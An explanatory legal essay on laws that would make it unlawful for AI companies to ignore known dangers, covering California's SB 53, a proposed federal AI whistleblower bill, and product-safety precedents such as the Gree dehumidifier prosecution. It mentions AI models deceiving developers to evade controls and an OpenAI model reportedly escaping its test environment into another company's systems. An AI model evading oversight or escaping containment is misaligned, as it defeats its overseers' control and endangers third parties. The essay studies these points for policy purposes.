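# Laws that make it a violation not to respond to a known danger from AI

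## What it means to make inaction unlawful

A duty to act is a legal obligation to take protective steps once a stated condition is met, so that doing nothing is itself a breach. Most law on dangerous technology either sets rules in advance, such as a license or a compulsory test, or allows courts to award damages after someone is harmed. A duty to act begins when a company learns of a particular danger, and the company can breach it before anyone is harmed. Product safety law and public health law have contained such duties for decades. How far they should bind companies that build and use artificial intelligence is a newer question, and by late 2026 California and the European Union had answered it differently.

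The AI laws use some terms of their own. An AI model is a large mathematical function that a company tunes, or trains, on data until it can write, program or answer questions. The developer is the company that trains a model, or builds a system around one, and makes it available. The deployer is the company or public body that uses the system in its own product or operations. For example, a bank that answers customers' questions with a model it licenses from another company is a deployer. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators usually define this class by the computing power used in training, which must exceed 10^26 operations in California and, with exceptions, 10^25 in the European Union, according to a summary of the laws by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates such models.

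Suppose a developer releases a frontier model in January. In March, its safety team finds through testing that the model helps people with modest training complete laboratory steps with a pathogen where they would otherwise fail, and that they could not have found the same help in published sources. The team sends the results to the chief executive. For two months, the company does not restrict the model, warn anyone or tell an authority. Nobody misuses the model or comes to harm. What law, if any, has the company broken?

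In California, quite possibly none. Part of the explanation lies in recent statutes, but a good part is much older.

### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

The common law, which judges in England, the United States and other countries have built up case by case, treats causing harm very differently from failing to prevent it. *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty* (Abraham and Kendrick 2019) begins with the example of a pedestrian who steps out in front of a car. The driver must take reasonable care not to hit him, but a bystander who could easily pull him back has no obligation to do so. Lawyers call it misfeasance if the driver carelessly hits him, and they call the bystander's inaction nonfeasance. As a rule, only misfeasance leads to liability. The Supreme Court of California has said that someone who did not create a peril is not liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, merely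 for failing to help.

Under the second edition of the Restatement of Torts, a person who realizes that somebody else needs protection does not, for that reason alone, have a duty to provide it. The Restatement is a summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, a private body whose work courts often follow. A law that requires a response to a known danger departs from the common law by making knowledge of the danger a basis for a duty to act.

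English law draws much the same line. In *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), police officers came to a crash on black ice, cleared the debris, took away their own warning sign and left without doing anything about the ice. About twenty minutes later, another driver skidded on the same patch into an oncoming car, and both drivers died. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim against the police by one driver's widow. On the facts it had to assume, the officers had failed to protect her husband but had not made his position worse, and their role as professional emergency responders did not create a duty of care.

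The rule has exceptions, and the one that matters most for AI covers people who created the danger. Under the Restatement's third edition, somebody whose earlier conduct leaves a continuing risk must take reasonable care to reduce it, even if that conduct was blameless. In Abraham and Kendrick's example, a driver whose car stalls in the middle of the road must try to protect oncoming traffic, whether or not the stall was his fault. Another exception covers special relationships, such as those between innkeeper and guest or school and student, and courts have extended it to a therapist whose patient threatens a third person. English courts also recognize an exception for people who have what 39 Essex Chambers' *Case Summary* (2024) describes as a special level of control over the source of the danger. The police in *Tindall* did not have that control over the ice. A legislature can also create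 a duty, and Groninger's *No Duty to Rescue* counts statutes among the five general exceptions to the American rule.

The company with the pathogen results created a risk by releasing the model, so, like the driver, it is more than a bystander. The Restatement's commentary covers almost the same situation, explaining that a seller who fails to warn of a hidden danger in its own product has not merely stood by, because selling the product created the risk. The company probably has control as well, at least while the model runs on its own servers and it can restrict or withdraw the service. If it has published the model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can copy and run, it has lost most of that control, though it still created the danger. A special relationship is harder to find, since the people whom a pathogen would threaten are strangers to the company.

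Other people could know about the same danger and have much less of a duty to act. A deployer that happened to find the problem controls its own product but not the underlying model. A university researcher who found it from outside would be only a bystander, free under the common law to keep quiet.

Abraham and Kendrick doubt that the distinction is worth keeping. Their best evidence is the landlord whose faulty locks let in an attacker. For the same conduct, different courts in different decades have held that the landlord had no duty, an exceptional duty to protect, or only the ordinary duty of care everyone has. They also argue that the exception for people who created the danger swallows the rule, because creating a risk is what was supposed to separate misfeasance from nonfeasance. Weinrib (1980), in *The Case for a Duty to Rescue*, takes the distinction more seriously and traces it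 to deep intuitions about causation. The dispute matters little for a developer that has released a dangerous model, since it has a duty under either approach. It matters more for deployers and outsiders, and a drafter would do better to name which of them must act than to leave a court to decide whether their silence was an act or an omission.

### Four obligations and the pathogen case

The developer had a duty, but that does not mean anyone could enforce it in May, when there was no victim. People who argue about AI law often fail to distinguish four things that are separate here: liability for damages after harm, a general duty of care, a duty to report and a duty to act.

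Liability for damages is the easiest to rule out. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out that a tort claim needs an injured plaintiff and a causal chain from the defendant's conduct to the injury, and the pathogen case has neither. Courts can sometimes order a dangerous activity to stop before it hurts anyone, but that is a separate remedy. Even after an attack, the claim would be difficult. Courts tend to treat a criminal's misuse of a product as breaking the causal chain if the maker could not have foreseen it, and some have protected gun manufacturers even where the misuse was foreseeable. The March test results would make it very hard for this developer to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable. But even if the claim succeeded, the company could pay only what it has, so, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, the threat of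 damages is a weaker deterrent when the harm exceeds the company's worth, as it would in a pandemic.

A duty of care is wider, and it exists before any harm. It requires reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, whether or not anyone has found a particular danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier developers already owe this duty to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. A jury could well decide that two months of doing nothing fell short of reasonable care. But under ordinary negligence law only an injured person can sue, so without an injury the case would never reach a jury. A legislature could let a regulator enforce the duty without an injury, but the regulator would have to argue in each case about what was reasonable, with no agreed point by which the company had to act.

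Relying on negligence has another problem. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) defends negligence as the best foundation for tort law in this area, but still concludes that liability after the fact is "in certain respects perverse", because it discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. In the pathogen case, the March report would be a plaintiff's best evidence, and a company that had never run the tests would have no such report to hand over. Any rule that depends on what a developer knew has some of the same problem.

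A duty to report is narrower: the company must tell an authority about a danger or incident, without necessarily fixing it. California has one in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the law, gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition of an incident has four branches:

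- access to a model's weights, or tampering with or theft of them, without authorization, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception, outside a test designed to provoke it, to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

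The pathogen results fit none of the four branches, because three require actual harm and the fourth concerns deceptive models. The gap is at least partly deliberate. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative analysis from the final week of debate, lists changes made to address opponents' concerns, including one that narrowed some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

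SB 53's other disclosure rules do not cover this case either. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new or substantially modified model, but these tests came after the release. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, but the danger here comes from the public's use. The company would have broken the rule against materially false statements if it had announced in April that its model posed no biological risk, but it did not break that rule by staying silent. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* concludes that the burden of reporting such a danger falls on employees. The statute protects certain staff if they disclose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health arising from a catastrophic risk, but does not require them to do so. The AI Whistleblower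 Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would provide similar protection under federal law.

Even if a report had been due and the company had filed it on time, it could have left the model exactly as it was. Only a duty to act would make that choice unlawful, and SB 53's own terms do not include one. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) finds no substantive safety mandate in the law and no requirement that a developer be able to shut a model down. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a multi-author report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains why: the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks, and in the meantime it relies on companies to design their own risk management.

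A law can still create a duty to act indirectly. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then to comply with it. Transformer's account, in which a developer need take no action on a newly discovered risk until harm has occurred, omits this requirement. If the company's framework promised to restrict any model that passed a certain level of biological capability, and this model passed it in March, two months of inaction would be a violation with a penalty of up to $1 million. If the framework promised only to review such results, the company may not have violated the law. The developer therefore defines its own duty, and a vaguer framework gives it less to violate. The same two months would be harder to defend under the EU's AI Act, which does not leave the duty wholly to the company. METR's summary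 lists both assessing and mitigating risk among the obligations on developers of the largest models, and the European AI Office has been able to enforce these obligations since August 2, 2026.

### What a duty to act has to fix

A rule that plainly covered the pathogen case would have to settle five things.

1. The danger. The drafter must fix how serious and how specific it has to be. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident with one of a few listed causes. One of those causes is "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon. Help that gets a novice past a few failed steps may be real and still fall short of that.

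2. The duty holder. The developer is the obvious candidate, but a deployer may learn of the danger first, and a small developer may have a dangerous model too. Most of SB 53's obligations apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

3. Knowledge. In the invented case the chief executive has the results, so the company has actual knowledge: one can show that it knew. The case would be harder if the report had stopped with a junior tester, or if the company had skipped tests that any careful developer would have run. A rule reaches the skipped tests only if it accepts constructive knowledge, meaning what a reasonable company in the same place would have known. The danger and the knowledge together make up the trigger, the facts that bring the duty into force.

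4. The response. The law has to indicate what corrective action is enough (a restriction, a warning, a repair, withdrawal) and how soon it must come. Without a deadline, or some standard for setting one, nobody can say whether the company was already in breach after two days or only after two months.

5. The sanction. Somebody must be able to enforce the rule when there is no victim, and the penalty must be large enough to notice. Legislators cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million before passing it, which for a company just above the revenue threshold is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Whether victims may also sue is a separate choice. In *Tindall* the police had statutory duties to protect the public, and the court held that failing in them did not by itself make the police liable in negligence. A drafter who wants private claims should write them in.

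How much danger and evidence should trigger a duty to respond depends on what response the law requires. If the law at first requires a company only to investigate and restrict the dangerous function, the threshold of danger can be fairly low, because a false alarm does little harm. A rule that can force a widely used model off the market should require more serious danger and stronger evidence.

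## Choosing the legal form of the rule

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, contains a clause very close to the rule needed in the pathogen case. The bill defines an "AI violation" as either any violation of federal law connected with AI or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Such a failure counts as a violation even if it injures no one and breaks no other law.

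The bill uses this definition only to decide which workers an employer may not punish, so it does not create a duty to act, although the definition looks like one when read on its own. A tester could bring a claim if the company with the pathogen results fired her for reporting its two months of inaction, but the company would not break any rule in the bill by leaving the model unchanged. Bullock and Arnold (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, count this in the bill's favor in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, writing that it "imposes no affirmative obligations on affected companies".

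### Who gets protection, and what they can recover

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They may report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or Congress. They may also report inside the company to a supervisor or someone with the authority to deal with the problem. The bill does not protect workers who go to the press.

The worker does not have to be right, as long as she "reasonably believes" that the conduct is an AI violation. This is stricter than a good-faith test, because an honest fear with no reasonable basis would not meet it. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, a commentary from the university's technology policy center, is therefore too generous in describing it as a good-faith test.

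A worker who suffers retaliation complains first to the Secretary of Labor. If there is no final decision within 180 days, she can sue in federal court and have a jury trial. She only has to show that her report contributed to the retaliation. If she wins, she gets her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and damages, including her legal costs. She cannot waive these rights by contract, so a nondisclosure agreement or a compulsory arbitration clause would not take them away.

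Double back pay may still fall well short of what a whistleblower lost if it leaves out equity. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, analyze the bill for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. They cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic, a frontier developer, at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Courts have not settled whether back pay includes unvested shares, so Gitau and colleagues want the bill to include equity expressly.

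They propose a good many other changes:

- protection for outside evaluators, who may test a model under an agreement with its developer without being its employees or contractors
- protection for reports that a company has broken a state AI law, since most AI law in the United States is state law
- a presumption of retaliation if the punishment comes within 90 days of the report
- a ban on contracts that discourage reporting, in place of a rule that only makes them unenforceable afterwards
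- protection for going public when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious
- fines of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, and prison terms for managers who willfully retaliate

The fines and prison terms would penalize retaliation much more heavily, but they would apply only to retaliation. A company that ignored the danger but did not retaliate against its staff would still face no penalty.

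The bill is still a proposal. The U.S. Senate's official record shows that it was referred to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on May 15, 2025, and PolicySoup, a site that tracks legislation, lists no activity on it since. Its best chance in 2026 was the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress treats as one it must pass. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons filed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defense bill in June. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8 and traced it to the version the committee reported on June 16 and the version the House passed on July 22. The senators filed their amendment after the committee had reported its version, so the clause can be in the final text only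 if the House version included it or the negotiators added it. Anyone citing the clause would need to check the defense act first.

### The dispute over "failure to appropriately respond"

Gitau and colleagues also want to delete the words that make protection depend on how the company responded to the danger. Their version of the bill would protect a report of any substantial and specific danger from AI, regardless of the company's response. Federal employees already have protection in those terms, and courts have been interpreting the phrase for three decades. The group argues that the words about the company's response have no precedent in federal whistleblower law and do harm in three ways. First, a worker must show that the response was inadequate, in addition to establishing the danger. Second, nobody knows what counts as an appropriate response, and finding out would take years of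 litigation. Third, an employer can point to any response, however cosmetic, and argue that the worker has no protection.

Bullock and Arnold, writing a year earlier, raised none of these worries. They considered the danger clause the most important part of the bill, because California's general whistleblower statute protects only reports of lawbreaking, and laws tend to lag behind new technology. In their example, a company's tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, misdescribes the test results in public and releases the model. It may well have broken no law, but the bill would protect an employee who told the government. The company's response in this example is plainly bad, though, so the disputed words are easy to apply.

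Other supporters describe the bill as if it did not contain those words. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, lists "substantial and specific dangers" among the things workers could report. Even Sayidali and colleagues, all three of whom worked on the analysis that calls for the deletion, describe protection for disclosing such a danger as the bill's defining feature.

Suppose the tester in the pathogen case goes to a federal agency in April. The company tells her it is "handling" the problem, and then fires her. Under the bill's wording, whether she is protected depends largely on what she knows about how the company is handling the problem.

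If the tester knows that the company's response consists of a filter that her team got past in an afternoon, she is probably protected. The reasonable-belief test applies to the response as well as to the danger, so she does not have to prove that the filter was inadequate, and Gitau and colleagues overstate the double burden somewhat. The company could still argue that no reasonable tester would have called its response a failure, and she would have to contest that before a jury.

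Her position is much worse if another team is working on the response and will not discuss it with her, so that she knows only the test results. She then has good grounds to believe there is a danger but hardly any to believe there has been a failure to respond to it. The bill covers her as Bullock and Arnold broadly describe it, but its text may not.

An early report is even harder to protect. If the employee had gone to the agency on the day the results came in, the company would not yet have had time to fail to respond. Sayidali and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They ask whether current law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and warned the government. The bill as drafted still leaves this unclear, because that employee would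 also have needed reason to think that OpenAI was not dealing with the risk. Its wording gives the weakest protection to the earliest reports, which leave the most time to prevent harm.

The bill does not have this problem when the danger is theft, because it separately protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. That definition applies whether or not the company responds badly, so a worker could report an unlocked server right away.

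Keeping the words about failure to respond would aim the protection at wrongdoing and leave out hazards that a company is managing well. It would also help companies protect their technical secrets, which is a legitimate interest. But the bill already restricts outside reports to officials and Congress, which meets most of the concern about secrets. Gitau and colleagues are right that a statute meant to protect workers should drop the words. A statute meant to bind companies would have to keep them, because the failure to respond is the whole violation.

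### California's protection for employees

California's SB 53 already protects certain staff who report a danger arising from a catastrophic risk, whether or not the company is handling the danger. The employee needs reasonable cause for the report. The statute also protects reports that the developer has violated SB 53.

The protection is also limited to employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who came across the pathogen results by chance would not be covered. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards that critics had sought. The danger must also meet SB 53's high threshold for a catastrophic risk. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* gives the example of an employee who learns that a chatbot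 fosters emotional attachment in its users and contributes to psychotic episodes. This danger to public health would probably not count as a catastrophic risk. The federal bill could cover it if the employee also had reason to think that the company was not responding properly.

SB 53 deals better with a company that says it is handling a danger. Large developers must set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, which Tech Policy Press' *Stopping AI Harm Starts With Protecting Whistleblowers* describes as an additional line of defense. They must also give the person who made the report a monthly update on the investigation and the steps taken. An employee who receives two empty updates has some evidence that the company failed to respond. It would be sensible to include these requirements in any federal law, whatever happens to the disputed wording.

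### Four forms and what each would catch

A drafter who wants companies to respond to known dangers can choose from at least four legal forms. They make different conduct unlawful and lead to different outcomes for the company that did nothing about its pathogen results between March and May.

| Legal form | What is unlawful | Result in the pathogen case |
|---|---|---|
| Protected disclosure | Punishing a worker who reports the failure | No violation unless the company retaliates |
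| Freestanding prohibition | Knowing of the danger and not responding adequately | Violation |
| Published commitments | Breaking the company's own safety policy | Violation only if the policy promised more than the company did |
| Official order | Disobeying an authority's instruction | No violation, since no authority knew |

Protected disclosure is the easiest form to enact. Bullock and Arnold found substantial enthusiasm for the federal bill in both parties and no substantial pushback from industry. Vague drafting also does little harm, because if a court reads "substantial and specific danger" too broadly, a company has to keep an employee it wanted to dismiss. And protected disclosure brings in information from people who may be the only ones who know about a danger.

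Its weakness is that the report need not lead to any action. Bullock and Arnold point to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, which has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. The commission can also take a company to court over what it learns from their tips. The AI bill, by contrast, offers workers no reward, and an agency that heard from the tester in April might have no power to do anything about the model.

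A law that holds companies to their published commitments, as SB 53 does, does not have to define an adequate response. A company knows its model better than a legislator does, can revise its policy faster than a legislature can amend a law, and has little basis for complaining that a rule it wrote is unclear. However, a company with a vague policy has little to violate. A policy can also make specific promises only about dangers its writers foresaw, while a duty to respond matters most when testing reveals a danger nobody expected.

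Outside review would help with both drawbacks. In June 2026, two members of the U.S. House of Representatives circulated a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Under the draft, licensed independent auditors would judge whether a developer's safety framework is adequate and whether the developer has adequately mitigated the risks it has detected. They would have to do more than check that the developer had kept its promises, so a company could no longer protect itself by promising little. The audit would work only if somebody could act on a bad result.

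An offense of ignoring an official order is the fairest to the company and the simplest to prove. The order specifies the danger, the required action and the deadline, so nobody has to argue about what the company knew or whether its response was appropriate. The company can also challenge the order before it risks a penalty. But the authority must first learn of the danger and have the expertise to decide what to order. Until it issues an order, a company that withholds its test results commits no offense, which gives companies a reason to conceal dangers. This form therefore needs to be combined with a duty to report or strong protection for whistleblowers. Even then, the public remains exposed while the authority decides what to do.

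Only the freestanding prohibition makes the company's inaction unlawful without depending on a brave employee, a well-written policy or an alert regulator. It would also help employees who report that a company ignored a known danger, because they would be reporting a violation of the law, and older statutes such as California's already protect such reports. But vague wording that matters little in an employment statute becomes a serious problem when it can lead to a fine. American courts can refuse to enforce a penalty if the rule gave no fair notice of what it prohibited, and the word "appropriately" gives very little notice. Like negligence liability, the prohibition may also discourage companies from testing. For serious dangers, the prohibition is still the best foundation, combined with a power to issue orders when the company and the authority disagree about the remedy.

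### Turning the bill's clause into a prohibition

A freestanding version of the clause might read as follows.

> (1) A developer that knows that an AI model it has made available poses a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security must take corrective action that adequately reduces the danger. (2) A developer knows of a danger once an officer, or an employee whose job is to assess such dangers, has credible evidence of it. (3) By the deadline the agency has set by rule, the developer must restrict the dangerous function or take another step that protects the public at least as well. Opening an investigation alone does not satisfy this duty. (4) A developer that does not comply commits a violation, even if no one has been harmed. The agency may order corrective action and impose a civil penalty for each day the violation continues. (5) No employer may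 punish a worker for reporting a danger described in clause 1, whether or not the developer has responded to it.

Most of this is new, starting with the subject of the sentence. The bill refers to "any failure" without specifying whose. That is usually obvious in a dispute between a worker and an employer, but a prohibition has to name the person who must act. The redraft names only the developer, so a drafter who also wanted to cover deployers would have to add them.

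The redraft also has a narrower scope than the bill. The bill defines artificial intelligence to include any set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task, which would cover a spam filter. That breadth does little harm when it only lets more workers speak up, but in the redraft it would expose thousands of small software companies to penalties. The redraft also applies to a danger that a model "poses", where the bill has "may pose", because a company should have firmer evidence of a danger before it is penalized for inaction than a worker needs to report one.

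Paragraph 2 adds a knowledge requirement, which the bill leaves implicit in the word "respond". A company would also find this paragraph the easiest to exploit, by not running the tests or by keeping the results from the people the paragraph names.

"Adequately" in paragraph 1 is hardly clearer than "appropriately", so paragraph 3 sets a minimum. A possible alternative is the test in the House discussion draft, which treats mitigation of catastrophic risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. That test works as an overall judgment on whether to release a model, but it is poorly suited to a duty to respond. The developer of a very popular model could argue that the model's large benefits excused it from fixing a particular danger, even if the fix was cheap.

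Under the redraft, the company in the pathogen case would have been in breach as soon as the agency's deadline passed, since its chief executive had the results in March. The tester would also be in a much better position. An agency would ask what the company had done by the deadline, and "handling it" would be an adequate answer only if the company had restricted the model or protected the public equally well. Her protection would depend only on the danger. Missing the deadline would violate federal law, and the other branch of the bill's definition already allows workers to report such violations. Congress could then delete "failure to appropriately respond" from the whistleblower bill, as Gitau and colleagues ask, without losing the idea behind it.

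## Precedents in product safety law

The redrafted clause would be new to AI law, but companies that sell coffeemakers and cars have worked under similar rules for decades. The rules differ mainly in what a company must do once it knows of a danger. Under the US law on consumer products, the company must tell an agency, which then decides whether to seek a remedy. A carmaker must tell its regulator and also fix the car for free. In the European Union, the manufacturer of a dangerous consumer product must take corrective action immediately, without waiting for an instruction.

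### Section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act

Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Act in 1972 and set up the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to enforce it. *The Consumer Product Safety Act*, a legal overview by the Congressional Research Service, reports that the agency oversees about 10,000 types of product, from baby strollers to garage door openers. The CPSC had roughly 560 employees in 2017 and cannot inspect all these goods, so it relies heavily on companies to report the dangers they find.

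The central term in section 15, as it appears in the U.S. Code, is "substantial product hazard". A product presents one if it creates a substantial risk of injury to the public, either because it breaks a safety rule or because it has a defect. Under the statute, a defect can create such a risk because of the pattern of defect, the number of defective products distributed, the severity of the risk, "or otherwise". Under the CPSC's interpretive rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), any one of these factors can be enough. Even a single defective product can qualify if the potential injury is serious or likely.

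"Defect" has a broad meaning here, and a product can be defective even if the factory made it exactly as designed. One of the rule's examples is a kite made of electrically conductive material, which can electrocute someone on the ground if it catches on a power line. A knife's sharpness can injure people, but it is not in itself a defect, because a knife must be sharp to be useful.

Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers all have a duty to report. It begins when a company obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product does any of the following:

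- fails to comply with a consumer product safety rule, or with a voluntary standard on which the CPSC has relied
- fails to comply with any other rule, standard or ban that the CPSC enforces
- contains a defect that could create a substantial product hazard
- creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death

A company must report a defect that *could* create a substantial hazard, but the CPSC can order a recall only if the product presents one. The duty to report therefore begins before anyone has established that the product is dangerous. *Duty To Report Questions*, the CPSC's guidance for companies, confirms that the duty does not depend on an injury. A company is excused only if it actually knows that the CPSC already has adequate information.

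The statute requires the report "immediately", which the Code of Federal Regulations defines as within 24 hours. A company that is unsure whether it has to report may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days. After that, the agency presumes that the company knows whatever a diligent investigation would have found, so it gains nothing by investigating slowly. If AI law had the same timetable, the developer in the pathogen case would have had to report within about two weeks of getting its test results.

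CPSC staff then investigate and make a preliminary determination. They grade the hazard A, B or C by the likelihood and severity of injury, and negotiate a plan with the company. The plan may include a halt to sales, a public warning, repairs, replacements or refunds. A company can avoid the preliminary determination by starting a recall almost at once under the Fast Track program. If negotiations fail, Section 15, which also contains the duty to report, allows the CPSC to order corrective action, though the agency seldom does so. It must generally hold a formal hearing first, and the company can challenge the order in court. In the meantime, the CPSC can ask a court to stop sales.

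Reporting a hazard does not count as admitting a defect, and the company may deny in the report itself that its product is defective. Many reports lead to no corrective action. The CPSC must also usually keep the report confidential unless it brings a case over the hazard, reaches a settlement, publishes a health or safety finding or has the company's consent. These protections make it reasonable to require a report on fairly weak evidence.

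A company that knowingly fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $120,000 for each violation and up to $17.15 million for a related series of violations. "Knowingly" covers what the company should have known (constructive knowledge) as well as what it actually knew. CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021) set these penalty limits from January 2022. The statute requires the limits to be adjusted for inflation every five years, and the next adjustment was due by December 1, 2026, for violations from January 2027.

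A knowing and willful violation is also a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, and prosecutors can charge individual directors, officers and agents. Until 2008, they could do so only if the CPSC had first sent a notice of noncompliance and the violation continued. Congress removed that condition, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, so a company can now commit the crime before the agency has heard of the danger.

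### Late reports and quiet fixes

Most of the CPSC's civil penalties are for reporting late. In a 2016 statement, CPSC commissioners counted about 5,300 reports and 120 penalties over ten years. Almost 40 percent of the penalties concerned clothes with drawstrings. It is hard to tell from these numbers how many companies never reported. The chairman complained that some companies chose to "get through the season" before reporting and treated the penalty as a cost of doing business. That calculation made sense when the maximum penalty was $1.825 million, before Congress raised it to $15 million in 2008.

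Companies that report late have often known about the problem for years. Applica, which later became part of Spectrum Brands, sold a coffeemaker with a carafe handle that could snap off while someone was pouring. Complaints began in November 2008. By May 2009, the company had at least 60 reports of broken handles, some involving burns, and had designed a stronger handle. It told its supplier to scrap the remaining old carafes but kept shipping those it already had until they ran out. In June 2009, the CPSC wrote to remind the company of its duty to report. The company reported in April 2012, after about 1,600 complaints and a class action, and called its recall request a "strategic response to a lawsuit without merit". In *United States of America v. Spectrum Brands, Inc* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin found that the report was years late.

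Shimano, which makes bicycle parts, had a similar problem with cranksets that came apart while people were riding. According to *The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting* (Henry, O'Donnell and Gopal, 2026), the company received thousands of warranty claims between 2013 and 2022 and made nine design and manufacturing changes. It did not report the problem until it recalled 680,000 cranksets in September 2023, and in March 2026 it agreed to pay $11.5 million.

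Both companies made their future products safer but left existing owners with the old ones. A duty to report works well against such quiet fixes, because the design change is evidence that the company knew about the problem.

Spectrum also argued that the reporting rule was unconstitutionally vague. It said any product "could" create a hazard, so an envelope maker would have to report paper cuts. The court found this argument close to frivolous. It said that many valid laws use standards such as "substantial risk", and that the obvious solution for a company was "when in doubt, report." The court accepted that this would produce unnecessary reports, but thought Congress had preferred them to a rule that left consumers exposed to dangers only the manufacturer could see. According to government evidence, fewer than 20 percent of reports outside the Fast Track program led to a finding of a substantial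 hazard.

The decision is encouraging for a rule about "substantial and specific danger", but less so if the rule requires corrective action. A company unsure whether section 15 requires it to report can protect itself by sending a confidential report that admits nothing, but an AI developer has no similarly easy way to stay within the law when it is unsure whether it must restrict a popular model.

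In their statement, the commissioners also saw no reason to reduce a penalty "simply because good fortune smiled on a company's dangerous product", and thought that the risk should count for more than the number of injuries. The statute is less clear, since it lists both the severity of the risk and the "occurrence or absence of injury" among the factors. For AI dangers that are rare but catastrophic, a drafter should settle the point in the text. Otherwise, a company could argue for a token penalty whenever nothing had yet gone wrong.

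### The Gree dehumidifiers

The most serious case under section 15 concerns dehumidifiers that caught fire. Gree Electric Appliances of Zhuhai, China, made them, and Gree USA, a California company, imported and sold them. Charley Loh was Gree USA's chief executive and part owner, and Simon Chu was its chief administrative officer.

According to the summary of the indictment in Retail & Consumer Products Law's *Corporate Executives Are Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report* (2025), a customer sent the two men a video of a burning dehumidifier in July 2012. In August, Chu had the plastic tested. Prosecutors said that the men knew by September that the machines were defective and could catch fire, but kept selling them for at least six months without telling the CPSC. The first recall came in September 2013. Recall notices eventually listed more than 450 reported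 fires, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Corporate Executives Convicted in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*.

In 2016, the Gree companies agreed to a civil penalty of $15.45 million, close to the maximum for a related series of violations. In October 2021, they accepted a $91 million resolution of the criminal case. Two of them, Gree Zhuhai and Gree Hong Kong, entered into a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop the charges if the company keeps to the terms. They also had to compensate any victims of the fires who had not yet been paid. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Executives Sentenced Under CPSA for Not Reporting Product Hazards* (2025), Gree USA pleaded guilty to willfully failing to report, and a court fined it $500,000 in April 2023. The total could far exceed the civil maximum because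 a general federal statute allows criminal fines of up to twice the gain or loss from the crime.

Loh and Chu, whom prosecutors had indicted in March 2019, were not part of that deal. The D&O Diary, a legal blog, notes that they chose to go to trial. On November 16, 2023, a Los Angeles jury convicted both of conspiracy to defraud the CPSC and of failing to report. The jury acquitted them of wire fraud, according to Audacy's *2 Southern California executives convicted in dehumidifiers scheme case*. In June 2025, the judge sentenced Chu to 38 months in prison and a $5,000 fine, and Loh to 40 months and a $12,000 fine. They were the first individuals criminally convicted of failing to report under the Act.

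Both men appealed their convictions and sentences to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to Cooley's *First-Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025). *Landmark Product Safety Conviction Faces 9th Circ. Appeal* (Capriel, 2025) dates one of the filings to June 24, 2025. Until that court rules, the case is weaker authority than its publicity suggests, so a drafter should check the status of the appeal before relying on it.

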